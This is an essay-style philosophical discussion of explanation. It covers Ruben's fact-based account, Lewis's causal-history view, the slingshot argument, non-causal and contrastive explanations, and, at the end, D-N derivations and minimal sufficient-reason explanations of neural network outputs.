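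Ruben is only partly right to attribute the same view to David Lewis. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis holds that the thing explained is an event, but the explanation is information about the event's causal history. "A hurricane was among the causes" and "something reported in *The Times* was among the causes" convey different information, even though the same event makes both true. The second leaves open whether the deaths resulted from a storm, a battle or an epidemic. Lewis lists this as a fault in an explanation, because the remaining possibilities are too different from one another.

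However, Lewis refuses to say whether such a faulty explanation still counts as an explanation, and Ruben's argument depends on the answer. If the newspaper sentence gives a true but very weak explanation, "explains" may be transparent after all. The case for calling the sentence false is stronger when it uses "because". "They died because an event occurred that *The Times* reported on Tuesday" suggests that the report had something to do with the deaths, and few people would accept it. This supports Ruben, whose theory is about because-sentences, but it does not show that every use of "explains" works the same way.

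### What facts add to events

If the house burned with a purple flame because the burning material contained titanium, the short circuit explains why the house burned and the titanium explains why the flame was purple. Ruben counts the burning and the purple burning as one event, so he needs two facts about it to distinguish the explanations. He rejects counting them as two events, and argues that doing so would not be enough anyway, because of the problem about temperature below.

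The phrase "the fact that" selects the features of a thing that are supposed to matter. Aristotle used "as" for the same purpose. Polyclitus explains a statue as a sculptor, but not as a pale man or a musical man. If any of the selected features is irrelevant, Ruben counts the whole explanation as false. The subject of the sentence can also introduce features. Ruben accepts that a tidal wave followed because the hurricane reached force 10, but not that it followed because the event reported in *The Times* reached force 10. He admits that readers may hesitate over this example, since "force 10" makes it easy to guess what kind of event the newspaper reported.

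Two properties can differ even if exactly the same things have them. Philosophers often suppose, as an example, that all and only animals with hearts have kidneys. Even so, a dog's having a heart is a different fact from its having a kidney, and an explanation of one need not explain the other. Ruben takes a similar example from N. L. Wilson. If the world contained only white sugar cubes, all and only white things would be cubes, but a cube's being white would still be a different fact from its being a cube. Likewise, "shows a wolf" and "shows snow" describe different features of a photograph, even if every photograph in a network's training set that shows one also shows the other.

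Explanation might relate true statements rather than facts. Ruben prefers facts because he thinks that they, unlike statements, contain the objects they are about. For example, the hurricane itself is part of the fact that the hurricane reached force 10. He says he has no other strong reason to reject the view that the difference is merely stylistic.

Facts also suit explanations that cite something that did not happen, such as "the plant died because nobody watered it". It is hard to find an event here that Strawson's natural relation could connect with the death. The usual strategy is to say that facts explain and that a causal relation between particular things underlies each explanation. Mendonça (2004), in *Explicação e Causação*, argues that this strategy fails for negative facts and unchanging states, and uses these cases to challenge the sharp division between causation and explanation.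 If Mendonça is right, facts may have a place in causation as well as in explanation.

### The slingshot

An argument that philosophers call the slingshot seems to show that if one fact explains another, then every fact explains it. The version that Ruben takes from Mackie is about classes, or collections of things. Let {x : x = x and the weather turned warm} be the class of all things that are identical with themselves, given that the weather turned warm. Everything is identical with itself, so this class contains everything if the weather turned warm and nothing if it didn't. The argument then runs:

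1. The fact that the weather turned warm explains the fact that the snow melted.
2. The fact that {x : x = x and the weather turned warm} = {x : x = x} explains the fact that the snow melted.
3. The fact that {x : x = x and Paris is the capital of France} = {x : x = x} explains the fact that the snow melted.
4. The fact that Paris is the capital of France explains the fact that the snow melted.

Line 2 replaces "the weather turned warm" with a logically equivalent sentence, which is true in exactly the same circumstances. Line 3 replaces one description of a class with another description of the same class, since both describe the class that contains everything. Line 4 again replaces a sentence with a logical equivalent. Any other true sentence could replace the one about Paris.

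Donald Davidson used this argument to deny that causation relates facts. If a fall from a ladder caused Smith's death, and Smith was the first man on the moon, then the fall caused the death of the first man on the moon. Causal statements are therefore transparent. If causation related facts, the step to line 3 would be legitimate, and any fact could replace any other as the cause. Davidson used the same argument against the theory that a sentence is true because it corresponds to a fact, since all true sentences would then correspond to the same fact.

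When applied to explanation, the argument fails at line 3. "The fact that … explains the fact that …" is not transparent, as the newspaper case shows, so we can't exchange two descriptions merely because they pick out the same class. Ruben accepts the step to line 2 without discussion, though he remarks that any weakness in the slingshot itself must be in that step.

Ruben's own account probably commits him to denying that logically equivalent statements are always interchangeable in explanations. "Jones is a man" is logically equivalent to "Jones is a man who either takes birth control pills or doesn't". The first explains why Jones isn't pregnant, but the second introduces an irrelevant feature, which on Ruben's view is enough to make an explanation false.

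### Four claims that cannot all be true

On the account so far, facts differ only if they involve different objects or properties, regardless of the words or concepts used to describe them. For example, the flame's purple colour matters, whatever word we use for it. Ruben agrees with Wilson that facts are the same if they have the same constituents in the same order. He denies J. L. Austin's claim that to speak of a fact is to speak of words and the world together, when it is applied to facts as people ordinarily think of them.

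This causes a problem when science discovers that two descriptions fit one property. The temperature of a gas depends on how fast its molecules move. In an ideal gas at absolute temperature *T*, the average energy of a molecule's movement from place to place is (3/2)*kT*, where *k* is a constant of nature. Ruben follows the common philosophical view that the temperature simply is this mean kinetic energy. He then sets out four claims about a sample of gas with temperature *t*, whose molecules have mean kinetic energy *m*:

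1. No fact about the physical world explains itself, even in part.
2. Having temperature *t* is the same property as having molecules with mean kinetic energy *m*.
3. The gas has temperature *t* because its molecules have mean kinetic energy *m*.
4. Facts with the same objects and the same properties are the same fact.

Claims 2 and 4 imply that the gas's temperature and its molecules' energy are the same fact. Claim 3 then implies that this fact explains itself, which contradicts claim 1.

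Ruben's solution is to distinguish two meanings of "fact". Claim 4 is true of ordinary facts, but claim 3 is true only of what he calls special or "epistemicized" facts. A special fact is an ordinary fact together with a *conceptualisation*, a way of thinking of the objects and properties in it. The same property can appear in one special fact as temperature and in another as mean kinetic energy, so the second special fact can explain the first without explaining itself. Explanation then relates four terms, two ordinary facts and a conceptualisation of each. Ruben compares this with Nathan Salmon's theory of belief, on which people believe a proposition through a particular way of grasping it.

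### Rejecting one of the claims

Rejecting claim 1 would not help much. Even if a fact could explain itself, "it has temperature *t* because it has temperature *t*" would cite the same fact as "it has temperature *t* because its molecules have mean kinetic energy *m*". We learn nothing from the first sentence, and to say why the second is better, we would have to mention how it describes the fact, which is Ruben's point.

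Claim 2 is doubtful as a general claim about temperature, because the radiation inside an otherwise empty oven has a temperature but contains no molecules. The claim is safer for ideal gases, and Ruben invites anyone who dislikes the example to use another in which a large-scale property turns out to be a small-scale one. A more radical critic could deny that there are any such examples and hold that a gas has two properties connected by a law of nature, one of which explains the other in the ordinary way. The critic must then say why the two always occur together, a question that does not arise if they are one property.

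The case for rejecting claim 3 is stronger. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that once we accept that heat is molecular motion, it makes no sense to ask why the two go together. Jaegwon Kim went further and argued that an identity only lets us redescribe a fact, not explain it. On this kind of view, the gas's temperature consists in the energy of its molecules, and that energy is not the reason why the gas has that temperature. The reason might be that someone put the gas in a hot oven, which Ruben also accepts as an explanation.

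Ruben points out that many philosophers have treated the reduction of one science to another as a model of explanation. Yet much of what the theory of molecules explains is something other than temperature itself. For instance, a sealed container of gas is under more pressure when it is hot because the molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Such explanations still hold if claim 3 is false.

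Rejecting claim 3 removes the contradiction but leaves open whether the description of a fact affects what it explains. Suppose a fire alarm goes off. One engineer says the air reached 60 °C, and another states the mean kinetic energy its molecules reached. By claims 2 and 4, the engineers have cited the same fact. Ordinary facts are enough for someone who thinks both engineers have explained the alarm equally well, but someone who thinks only one has explained it also needs conceptualisations. The contradiction therefore establishes Ruben's conclusion only for people who accept claim 3 or have firm views about cases like the alarm.

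Some philosophers reject claim 4 because they divide facts more finely. If facts are true thoughts, for example, two facts differ whenever someone could accept one and doubt the other. In a note, Ruben mentions Barry Taylor, who built facts out of something closer to the meanings of predicates than to properties. Ruben has little objection to such theories. He says the requirements of explanation stay the same if readers think that ordinary facts are already like his special ones.

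A theory that divided facts finely without bringing in thoughts or meanings would be a real alternative. It might say that the two facts have different structures in the world, whatever anyone thinks about them. Having molecules with a certain mean kinetic energy seems to be a complex property, involving molecules, motion and an average, and the description "temperature *t*" does not reveal this complexity. But by claim 2, there is only one property. If the structure belongs to the property, both facts have it. If it belongs only to one way of describing the property, the difference lies in how we conceptualise the property.

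### Cicero and Tully

The Roman orator Cicero is also known in English as "Tully". Ruben imagines someone who asks why Cicero's speeches stop in 43 BCE, the year he died. "Because Cicero died" answers the question, but "because Tully died" will puzzle someone who doesn't know that Tully was Cicero. Both answers cite the same ordinary fact, since each name picks out the man without attributing any property to him. Ruben concludes that the facts that explain must include names as well as conceptualisations, so Cicero named as "Cicero" may explain something that he doesn't explain when named as "Tully".

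This conclusion rests on what an uninformed listener can do with the answer. Ruben says the same about the newspaper case, but there he can add that appearing in *The Times* has nothing to do with causing deaths. He can't make a similar objection to "Tully", because the name introduces no feature at all. His rule that laws determine which descriptions explain does not help either, since no law of nature mentions Cicero by any name. A reader who knows the man only as Tully and asks why Tully's speeches stop will find "because Cicero died" just as mysterious.

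Ruben still thinks that explanation can be objective. He says that the relevance of a conceptualisation "may not be audience-relative", and compares explanation with knowledge. Knowledge involves people's minds, but nobody concludes from this alone that objective knowledge is impossible.

The comparison with knowledge shows that explanation need not be a matter of opinion, but it does not show that explanation is independent of the audience, because knowledge always belongs to someone. One doctor may know what caused a fever while another doesn't, and both are objective facts about the doctors. Similarly, whether "because Tully died" explains the end of the speeches could have an objective answer for each listener, and that answer could differ between listeners.

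Requiring the same name in the explanans and the explanandum would avoid this result. "Cicero's speeches stop because Cicero died" would then be an explanation, and "Cicero's speeches stop because Tully died" would not, whoever was listening. But a historian who used both names would surely accept the second sentence as true.

It seems better to treat the choice of name as Ruben treats the choice of how much to say about the plague. "Because Tully died" is then a correct explanation that some listeners cannot use until they learn who Tully was. Ruben would have to give up his claim about names, but he could keep his claim about conceptualisations, because the temperature example doesn't depend on ignorance in the same way. Even a physicist who knows that temperature is mean kinetic energy would reject "it has temperature *t* because it has temperature *t*".

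Another of Ruben's examples fits this treatment. Chemists identify water with H₂O. Ruben thinks that in some circumstances we can explain why ice is water by saying that it is H₂O, and in others why it is H₂O by saying that it is water. What people know and what puzzles them determine which explanation to give, but both are available whether or not anyone needs them.

### Whether explanations are representations

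For Ruben, an explanation has one part that is in the world, the ordinary fact, and another that depends on human thought. Others have tried to exclude thought altogether. *Ontic Explanation Is Either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (2018) cites Carrie Jenkins, who calls explanations "worldly things", and Carl Craver, who calls them "full-bodied things". On this "ontic" conception, as Craver puts it, explanations are facts, not representations, and cannot be right or wrong, or good or bad. The paper opposes this conception and doubts that such things deserve to be called explanations.

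A defender of the ontic conception can say that the hurricane explains the deaths and that "the event reported in *The Times*" is an unhelpful way to refer to the explanation. This is close to Woodward's view of events. *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* objects to theories that consider only the format or structure in which people represent scientific theories, but it grants that one such view is a plausible hypothesis about the psychology of understanding. So a theory could correctly describe what helps people understand the deaths without describing what explains them.

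The ontic conception can also accommodate much of Ruben's account. A blessing plays no part in dissolving sugar, and a heart is not a kidney, whatever anyone thinks about them. In these examples, an explanation must cite the right properties, and properties can be as much a part of the world as events. Ruben has a reason to include conceptualisations only in the examples where one property or one person has two descriptions, and those examples are the most open to dispute.

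*Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016) rejects the ontic conception and gives representation a larger role than Ruben does. It argues that we explain, in the first instance, a research programme's representation of a phenomenon rather than the phenomenon itself. This fits the way scientists simplify a phenomenon before they explain it. But if two research programmes represent the melting of snow differently, it is harder to say that they offer rival explanations of the same thing. Ruben can easily say that they do, because two special facts can share one ordinary fact.

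According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, most philosophers look for the right explanatory relations in the world and give human interests and capacities a marginal role at best. The paper's framework is meant to bring findings from the cognitive sciences into the philosophy of explanation. An account that begins with communication treats the listener who has never heard of Tully as an ordinary case. But it still has to distinguish this listener, who lacks a piece of information, from one who fully understands "because he took birth control pills" and is wrong to accept it.

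## Explanation as causal information, and explanations that are not causal

Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give someone information about its causal history. Listeners differ in what they know and want to find out, but the history is the same for all of them. In his example of a car crash, the causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car, each with causes of its own. The crash's causal history contains all of these causes and the relations of dependence between them.

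The crash's causal history is roughly tree-shaped, with many chains meeting in the crash, though some chains also share a root. For example, the driver's recklessness goes back to his childhood and is a cause of both the drinking and the bald tyre. However far back someone traces a chain, there are still intermediate links to fill in. The corner and the oncoming car caused a swerve, the swerve caused a skid on the ice, and the drunk driver braked in response, which made things worse.

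Lewis says that one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened, or would have been much less probable, without the other. An event's causes are the events it depends on, directly or through a chain of such dependence. His account of explanation doesn't rely on this analysis of causation, so someone who defines causes in terms of interventions could also accept the account.

When people argue about whether "the cause" of the crash was the tyre, the drink or the driver's upbringing, Lewis thinks they disagree only about which part of the crash's causal history matters most for their purposes. The birth of the driver's grandmother is also part of that history, but hardly anyone would have a reason to mention it.

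### Partial, general and negative information

Naming a cause is the simplest way to give causal information, but there are others. An engineer can say that a bridge collapsed through resonance before anyone knows what set it vibrating. Lewis also counts "we have lungs because they keep us alive" as causal information. It conveys that lungs came from whatever process produces organs that keep animals alive, even if the speaker doesn't know what that process is.

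Some causal information is negative. If someone asks why a CIA man was present when a foreign dignitary dropped dead, the answer that it was a coincidence names no cause but rules out a plot. Even the joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" is slightly informative, according to Lewis. It rules out the possibility that opium is inert and merchants secretly give each user a real sedative.

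The account also covers kinds of event. We explain why struck matches light by describing what the histories of such lightings have in common: friction, small hot spots, and a compound that releases oxygen when heated. These descriptions can have exceptions. Meteorologists know a lot about what usually happens in storms, even if the exact laws about storms are too complicated for anyone to discover. Lewis suggests that scientists may look for general explanations of this sort much more often than for general laws.

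### Railton's ideal text

Peter Railton developed a similar picture that keeps Hempel's appeal to laws. In Lewis's description, Railton associates each event with an enormous "ideal text" made up of D-N arguments. The conclusion of one argument serves as a premise of the next, as with the proofs in a mathematics textbook, and the last arguments lead to the event itself. People explain an event by giving some information about what its text contains, and nobody writes out the text in full.

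Railton also changed Hempel's treatment of chance. To explain why a radon atom decayed within 3.82 days, Railton first deduces from laws about radon that the atom had a 50 per cent chance of decaying in that time. He then adds, as a separate statement, that it did decay. The deduction would be just as good if the chance were one in a million, since its conclusion concerns only the chance. Railton's account therefore answers the question about improbable events that Salmon put to the argument theory, but it departs from that theory because the explanation is now an argument plus a separate statement.

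Railton accepts that not every sound D-N argument belongs in the text, and he uses causal terms to say which ones do. Lewis accepts that producing a suitable D-N argument is one way to give causal information. Railton still thinks the laws themselves are part of what an explainer conveys. Lewis disagrees, but he doubts that anyone can settle the matter. We would have to ask whether a person who knew all the causes and none of the laws could explain everything, and he sees no reason to trust our intuitions about such a person.

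### How much is complete

Lewis replaces Hempel's note about a hidden treasure with coins from a shipwreck, scattered over the sea bed. Each coin is worth having and is also a clue to where others may lie, but nobody will ever find them all. Our ancestors may never have stated a law of nature quite correctly, in which case they never had a complete D-N argument. But they knew a lot about what caused what, so it would be absurd to conclude that they had no explanations.

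A D-N argument is complete in one respect, because it lists causes that are together sufficient for the event. Lewis sees nothing special in this, since another explanation might be complete in listing a set of seventeen causes, or a set that goes back to the nineteenth century, and any of these explanations may omit what the listener wants to know. Lewis counts only the whole truth about the causal history as a complete explanation, and Railton counts only the whole ideal text.

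Ruben objects that no one could meet so high a standard, but this has little force against Lewis, who never asks anyone to meet it. The more important question is whether an explanation has a natural stopping point short of the whole history. "The match lit because someone struck it" leaves out the oxygen. Ruben can call this explanation partial and one that lists all the relevant conditions full, whatever the listener cares about. On his view, the conditions a second earlier would also fully explain the event. For Lewis, mentioning the oxygen just gives the listener more causal information. Ruben's distinction is useful, but unlike Lewis's account, it applies only where an exceptionless law shows that nothing is missing.

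How much a cause contributed is a separate question from how many causes an explanation includes. *Partial Explanations in Social Science* (2012) bases its notion of a partial explanation on the degree of causation, or "effect size".

### What would count as a non-causal explanation

Lewis holds that every explanation of a particular event is causal. Whether this is a substantial claim depends on what "causal" means. According to Ruben, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defines the "causal net" as whatever structure of relations science describes. On that definition, all scientific explanations are trivially causal.

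Ruben is also wary of rejecting the causal view too easily. Some critics cite laws that connect simultaneous states as non-causal, assuming that a cause must come before its effect. But when a locomotive starts to move, it causes the carriage rigidly attached to it to move, and both seem to start at the same moment. Other critics cite the law of inertia, by which a projectile keeps its velocity when no force acts on it. J. L. Mackie answered that the projectile's earlier motion causes its later motion, even though its velocity does not change.

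Ruben therefore relies on only two features of causation: nothing causes itself, and causal connections are contingent. The cause could have occurred without any effect, and the effect without any cause.

### One state under two descriptions

Ruben holds that the energy of a gas's molecules explains its temperature. If it does, the explanation cannot be causal, because the energy and the temperature are supposed to be the same state, and a state cannot cause itself.

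Lewis's own theory of causation leads to the same result. He allows an event to cause itself in a time-travel story, where it causes a second event that in turn causes the first. But the second event must be distinct from the first, meaning that they have no part in common, and the gas provides no such event.

Ruben thinks the most important cases of this kind explain a whole by its parts. For example, a straw hat can lose its shape because the pieces of straw are floppy. The hat is just straw and string, so the straw's floppiness doesn't act on it from outside.

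Lewis could try to include these explanations on a technicality, because he defines an event's causal history to contain the event itself. A new description of the gas's state would then be information about that state's causal history. But he also says that we can't explain an event just by saying that it took place. He would have to show why saying so in terms of molecules is any better, and Ruben's answer, that the state now falls under a different conceptualisation, has nothing to do with causes. A safer defence is to deny, as Kim did, that an identity explains anything. The straw hat makes this defence less attractive, because few people would deny that the floppy straw explains the floppy hat.

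### Dispositions

Salt is soluble in water because of its ionic structure. This explains a disposition, which is how something would behave in certain conditions, so the explanation holds even for salt that never gets wet. Ruben considers the view that the structure cannot be the cause of the solubility, because an effect could have occurred without any cause, whereas nothing could be soluble without some structure that made it soluble.

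That premise may not hold for all dispositions. Electrons are disposed to repel one another, and physicists know of no smaller structure that underlies this. Sugar raises a different question, because it is also soluble but has a molecular structure, not an ionic one. Someone might say that being soluble is the same property as having any one of the suitable structures. The explanation would then be a complicated identity, not a new kind of case. Ruben leaves this open and claims only that dispositions provide further non-causal explanations if their relation to structure is neither causation nor identity.

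Lewis discusses Walt, who is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies. Lewis agrees that the antibodies don't cause the immunity, but denies that citing them explains an event. On his analysis, it explains the fact that *something* protects Walt by giving an instance, namely that the antibodies protect him. Walt's having antibodies is an event with causes, but citing the antibodies doesn't explain that event.

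Ruben objects that the instance is a disposition too. We would explain the fact that something makes salt soluble by the fact that a certain structure does, and this second fact is about what one particular structure would do. Lewis must therefore accept singular facts about dispositions. But on his view any such fact that we can explain turns out to be a general "something or other" fact, so he must deny that anyone can explain the singular facts as they stand, which Ruben finds arbitrary.

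The objection works against the view that all explanations of singular *facts* are causal. Lewis defended a narrower view about *events*, which Ruben restates in terms of facts, assuming that the change makes no difference. It makes a difference here because Walt's immunity is a fact about him but not an event, so Lewis can leave it outside his theory. His theory then doesn't cover a very common type of explanation.

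### Twenty-three strawberries

In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (2013), Marc Lange discusses a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children, without cutting any, and fails because 23 is not divisible by three. Ordinary causes led to her having three children and 23 strawberries. But Lange argues that the explanation works by showing that her failure was more strongly inevitable than causal laws could make it, since she would have failed even under different laws of motion.

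The example fits what Salmon calls the modal conception of explanation, which he attributes to Mellor. On this conception, we explain an event by showing that it had to happen, given the other circumstances. Lewis rejects this as a general requirement, because chance events don't have to happen and a good explanation should not suggest that they do. He could still agree that when an event did have to happen, this is worth showing.

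Lewis might treat the strawberries as he treats a collapsing star. The star stops shrinking because any denser state would violate the Pauli exclusion principle, a law of quantum physics that prevents certain particles from sharing a state. Lewis says this gives us negative information, that nothing stopped the collapse. Similarly, we learn from the arithmetic that neither clumsiness nor a greedy child caused the mother's failure. Yet someone could know that nothing interfered with her and still wonder why she failed. The arithmetic also explains that, which Lewis's treatment leaves out.

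Arithmetic alone is not enough for an explanation either. If a mother of three has shared her strawberries equally, we can infer that she didn't have 23, but the equal sharing doesn't explain why she didn't. That depends on how many she picked or bought. Carl Craver and Mark Povich made this objection to Lange in 2017. It has the same form as the flagpole problem, and they concluded that facts about the world beyond the mathematics must determine the direction of explanation.

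Defenders of causal accounts could restrict them to natural science and exclude mathematics. Nickel argues against all such restrictions because they imply that the conditions for a true because-sentence vary with the subject matter, and he thinks our use of "because" doesn't vary in that way. The strawberry example is also awkward for a restricted theory, since its explanation combines a particular event with a mathematical fact.

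### Explanation and dependence

Ruben keeps what he regards as the causal theory's insight, that we explain a thing by showing what makes it as it is, but rejects the assumption that only causes make things as they are. He draws on Kim's *Noncausal Connections* (1974), which argues that there are several relations by which one thing can determine another. When Socrates died in prison, his wife Xanthippe became a widow. His death did not cause this in the ordinary sense, since she became a widow at that very moment, wherever she was, and given that they were married, no law of nature was needed to connect the two. Kim also held that these were two events, because they occurred in different places.

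Lewis could reply that becoming a widow is not a genuine event, because it consists entirely in something that happens to someone else. Ruben doesn't insist on the example. His general claim, which he calls a realist theory of explanation, is that an explanation succeeds only if some dependence relation in the world connects what explains with what it explains. Causation is one such relation, and he allows that a cause may only make its effect probable. On this view, the blessing doesn't explain why the sugar dissolves, because the dissolving doesn't depend on the blessing.

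This explains little unless we can say which relations count. Ruben himself calls the unifying idea ambiguous, since "makes" can mean "causes", "composes" or "is the structure behind". If a relation qualified merely because people accept explanations that rely on it, realism would be as trivial as the claim that all explanation fits into van Fraassen's causal net.

Identity is a particularly odd member of the list because it is symmetric. Dependence normally runs one way, as when a shadow depends on a flagpole, but if water is H₂O, then H₂O is water. Ruben lets either description explain the other, so the direction of the explanation comes from the people who want it rather than from the relation in the world.

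Elanor Taylor's *Against Explanatory Realism* (2018) rejects the view that all explanations give information about what determines the thing explained. A realist can reply that Ruben makes the claim only for singular explanations, so examples of other kinds don't refute him. The realist can also reply that a theory can require a dependence relation without listing every type, just as a doctor can require a cause without a philosophical analysis of causation. The requirement still excludes mere correlations, such as the one between Koplik spots and fever. This reply is convincing for causes and for parts and wholes, where we can check whether the dependence exists without first asking what explains what. It is much weaker for the strawberries example, because it is unclear in what sense a failure in a kitchen depends on a fact about numbers.

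### The right level of description

Even when an explanation is clearly causal, "c caused e" may not be enough. It doesn't specify which features of the cause were relevant, as in the newspaper example, or how much detail to give. Hilary Putnam considers a square peg, one inch wide, that won't go through a round hole one inch across. The square's diagonal is about 1.4 inches, so the corners catch. One could instead list every possible path of every particle in the peg and show that no combination of them takes the peg through the hole.

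Putnam concludes that what counts as an explanation depends partly on people's interests. Ruben answers that both are explanations and that interests determine only which is better. Lewis agrees that the second gives listeners more information than they can handle, but says this fault is not specific to explanations, since a description of Melbourne's tram network can have it too.

But the geometrical explanation seems to have an advantage besides convenience. It shows that any rigid peg of that shape and size would stick, whether wood or steel, which someone could miss even after reading the whole list of paths. Strevens removes whatever a derivation doesn't need, so he would keep the shape and rigidity and drop the paths.

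### Why this rather than that

Many why-questions also need a contrast. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

Lewis treats a contrast as a way of asking for a particular part of the causal history. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University had invited him. He also liked places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that would have been part of the history whichever city he had chosen. Similarly, citing the grandmother's birth doesn't explain why the driver crashed rather than got home safely, because her birth would have been part of the history either way.

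Other philosophers make the stronger claim that the thing explained always includes a contrast. Ruben gives two reasons why a contrast is unnecessary. First, some questions have no obvious contrast. If excellent teaching explains why Carl is a good philosopher, we can add "rather than not a good philosopher", but this only repeats that he is one. Second, Ruben thinks we can restate real contrasts in ordinary terms. To explain why a stone was in London rather than Boston one evening, we explain why it was in London and add that being there physically prevented it from being in Boston.

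Ruben has to treat contrasts between two cases differently. Suppose Jones has untreated syphilis and Smith doesn't, and Jones develops paresis. The syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith developed it. Jones's paresis didn't prevent Smith from having it too, so Ruben restates the contrast in terms of a necessary condition for paresis that Jones met and Smith didn't. He concedes that his two restatements may not cover every type of contrast.

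Contrasts are hard to dispense with because we can sometimes explain why something happened rather than an alternative without fully explaining why it happened, and sometimes explain why it happened without explaining the contrast. The syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith developed paresis, but it may not fully explain why Jones did, since few people with syphilis develop paresis. Lewis holds that the decay of a radon atom, a chance event, has a causal history, so we can explain why the atom decayed. We cannot explain why it decayed rather than surviving, because the history would have been exactly the same if it had survived. Ruben's "rather than not" was supposed to add nothing, but it seems to make a difference here.

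Hicks puts contrasts on both sides of an explanation and uses them to block a bad inference. In his example, he is tipsy because he drank a Pabst, and he drank a Pabst because he prefers it to Heineken, but that preference doesn't explain why he is tipsy. The first explanation contrasts drinking a Pabst with drinking nothing, and the second contrasts it with drinking a Heineken. Ruben could block the inference without contrasts, since the brand is irrelevant to the tipsiness and by his standard an irrelevant feature makes an explanation false. But he would then have to say that Hicks is tipsy because he drank a beer, not because he drank a Pabst. Most people would accept both explanations, and contrasts let us do the same.

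## Deductive explanations of what a trained model does

Trained networks suit the D-N account unusually well, because anyone who has the weights can deduce the output from the input. Consider a network with a single unit and three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of which is either 0 or 1. The unit's weights are 2, 1 and 1, and it outputs 1 if the weighted sum is greater than 2.5 and 0 otherwise. When all three inputs are 1, the forward pass amounts to this argument:

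- Whatever the inputs, the network outputs 1 if 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 2.5, and 0 if not.
- The inputs were x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1.
- Therefore the network output 1.

The sum is 4, so the conclusion follows. The argument has the same form for a network that labels photographs, even one with billions of weights. The general premise states the function that the weights define, and the particular conditions are the pixel values. According to Schuster and Boge (2025, *How can we trust opaque systems?*), Erasmus and colleagues conclude from this that the outputs of such networks have D-N explanations.

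### Whether a network's function is a law

The argument is valid, but it would not be without the general premise. Hempel also required empirical content. The function has none as a piece of mathematics, since 2 + 1 + 1 is 4 whether or not anyone builds a computer, so the premise has to be about a machine that runs the function. That premise could be false, for instance if a memory chip failed. The programs that run language models usually choose each word at random, using probabilities that the forward pass computes. One can then deduce only the probability of the word, as in Railton's treatment of the radon atom, unless the premises also list the random numbers that the program drew.

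It is less clear that the general premise is a law. Unlike the statement about the bald school board, it supports claims about what would have happened, such as that if x₁ had been 0, the sum would have been 2 and the output 0. But it is about one network, and further training could make it false. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network instantiates a law, and add that the proposal has little to do with how researchers explain networks. A defender could answer that Galileo's law of falling bodies is also about one object, the earth.

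The D-N account can avoid this dispute by replacing the general premise with the physical laws that govern transistors and treating the weights as particular conditions, in the form of charges stored in a chip. Woodward would not need this change, since he requires only a generalisation that holds under interventions on the input. So if the derivation fails to explain the output, it is not because it lacks a law.

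### A derivation with billions of steps

If a network labels a photograph of a dog in the snow "wolf" and someone asks why, writing out the forward pass would hardly satisfy them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that researchers still do not understand the network, even though they know every weight, can compute the output for any input and can change any part of the calculation as precisely as they like. They compare these researchers to a physicist who can see and move every particle in the universe.

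Besides being too long for anyone to take in, the derivation includes every pixel, even those that made no difference to the label, much as Putnam's list of particle paths includes everything about the peg. Someone who followed every step would know that the label had to be "wolf" but not whether the snow mattered. They could find out by changing the snow and repeating the whole calculation, but that would be another derivation. Hempel could reply that the original derivation is a complete explanation that is just too long to take in, but this would address only its length.

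An obvious response is to simplify the description of the network. Schuster and Boge describe a trade-off in which the most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description of it, and making that description easier to grasp always means leaving out detail. They cite Anders Søgaard's proposal to treat this as a minimisation problem that weighs the size of a simplified description against how far it departs from the network. Computer scientists who work with logic instead leave the network as it is and remove as many of the particular conditions as they can while those that remain still guarantee the output.

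### Sufficient reasons

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call what remains a *sufficient reason*. It is a set of the actual input values that meets two conditions:

- Every possible input that shares these values gets the same output.
- No smaller set contained in this one has that property.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same idea starting from abduction, reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it. They translate the network into a logical formula F, the input values into a formula C, and the output into a formula E. An explanation is a minimal part of C that, together with F, entails E. This is Hempel's schema with the network in place of the laws. A later survey, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), presents such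 explanations as answers to the question "why is the classifier's prediction c?"

The network with weights 2, 1 and 1 outputs 1 exactly when x₁ is 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1, which can be written "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)". For the input (1, 1, 1), fixing x₁ and x₂ at 1 guarantees the output whatever the value of x₃, and fixing x₁ and x₃ guarantees it as well. Fixing only x₁ doesn't, since (1, 0, 0) gives 0, and neither does fixing only x₂ and x₃, since (0, 1, 1) gives 0. The sufficient reasons are therefore {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Darwiche and Hirth call a value *necessary* if it appears in every sufficient reason, as x₁ does here, and they prove that changing one necessary value always changes the output.

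A program can find a sufficient reason by starting with all the input values and trying to remove each in turn. At each step, a solver searches for an input that keeps the remaining values but gets a different output. If there is no such input, the value is unnecessary and the program discards it. In the example, a program that tries to remove x₃ first ends with {x₁, x₂}, and one that starts with x₂ ends with {x₁, x₃}. The explanation someone receives can therefore depend on the order in which the program happens to test the values.

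A minimal set of inputs may not be the smallest. In an example from *FAME* (2026), a paper on computing such explanations for neural networks, x₁ alone guarantees the output, and x₂ and x₃ guarantee it together but not separately. Both sets are minimal, but only {x₁} is the smallest. The step-by-step procedure needs one search per input, whereas Ignatiev and colleagues note that finding a smallest set can take exponentially many. Even a single search can be slow. As *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) explains, a formula that is true for every input has an empty sufficient reason, so a method that found sufficient reasons for any formula would also determine whether any formula is always true. No known method does this quickly in every case.

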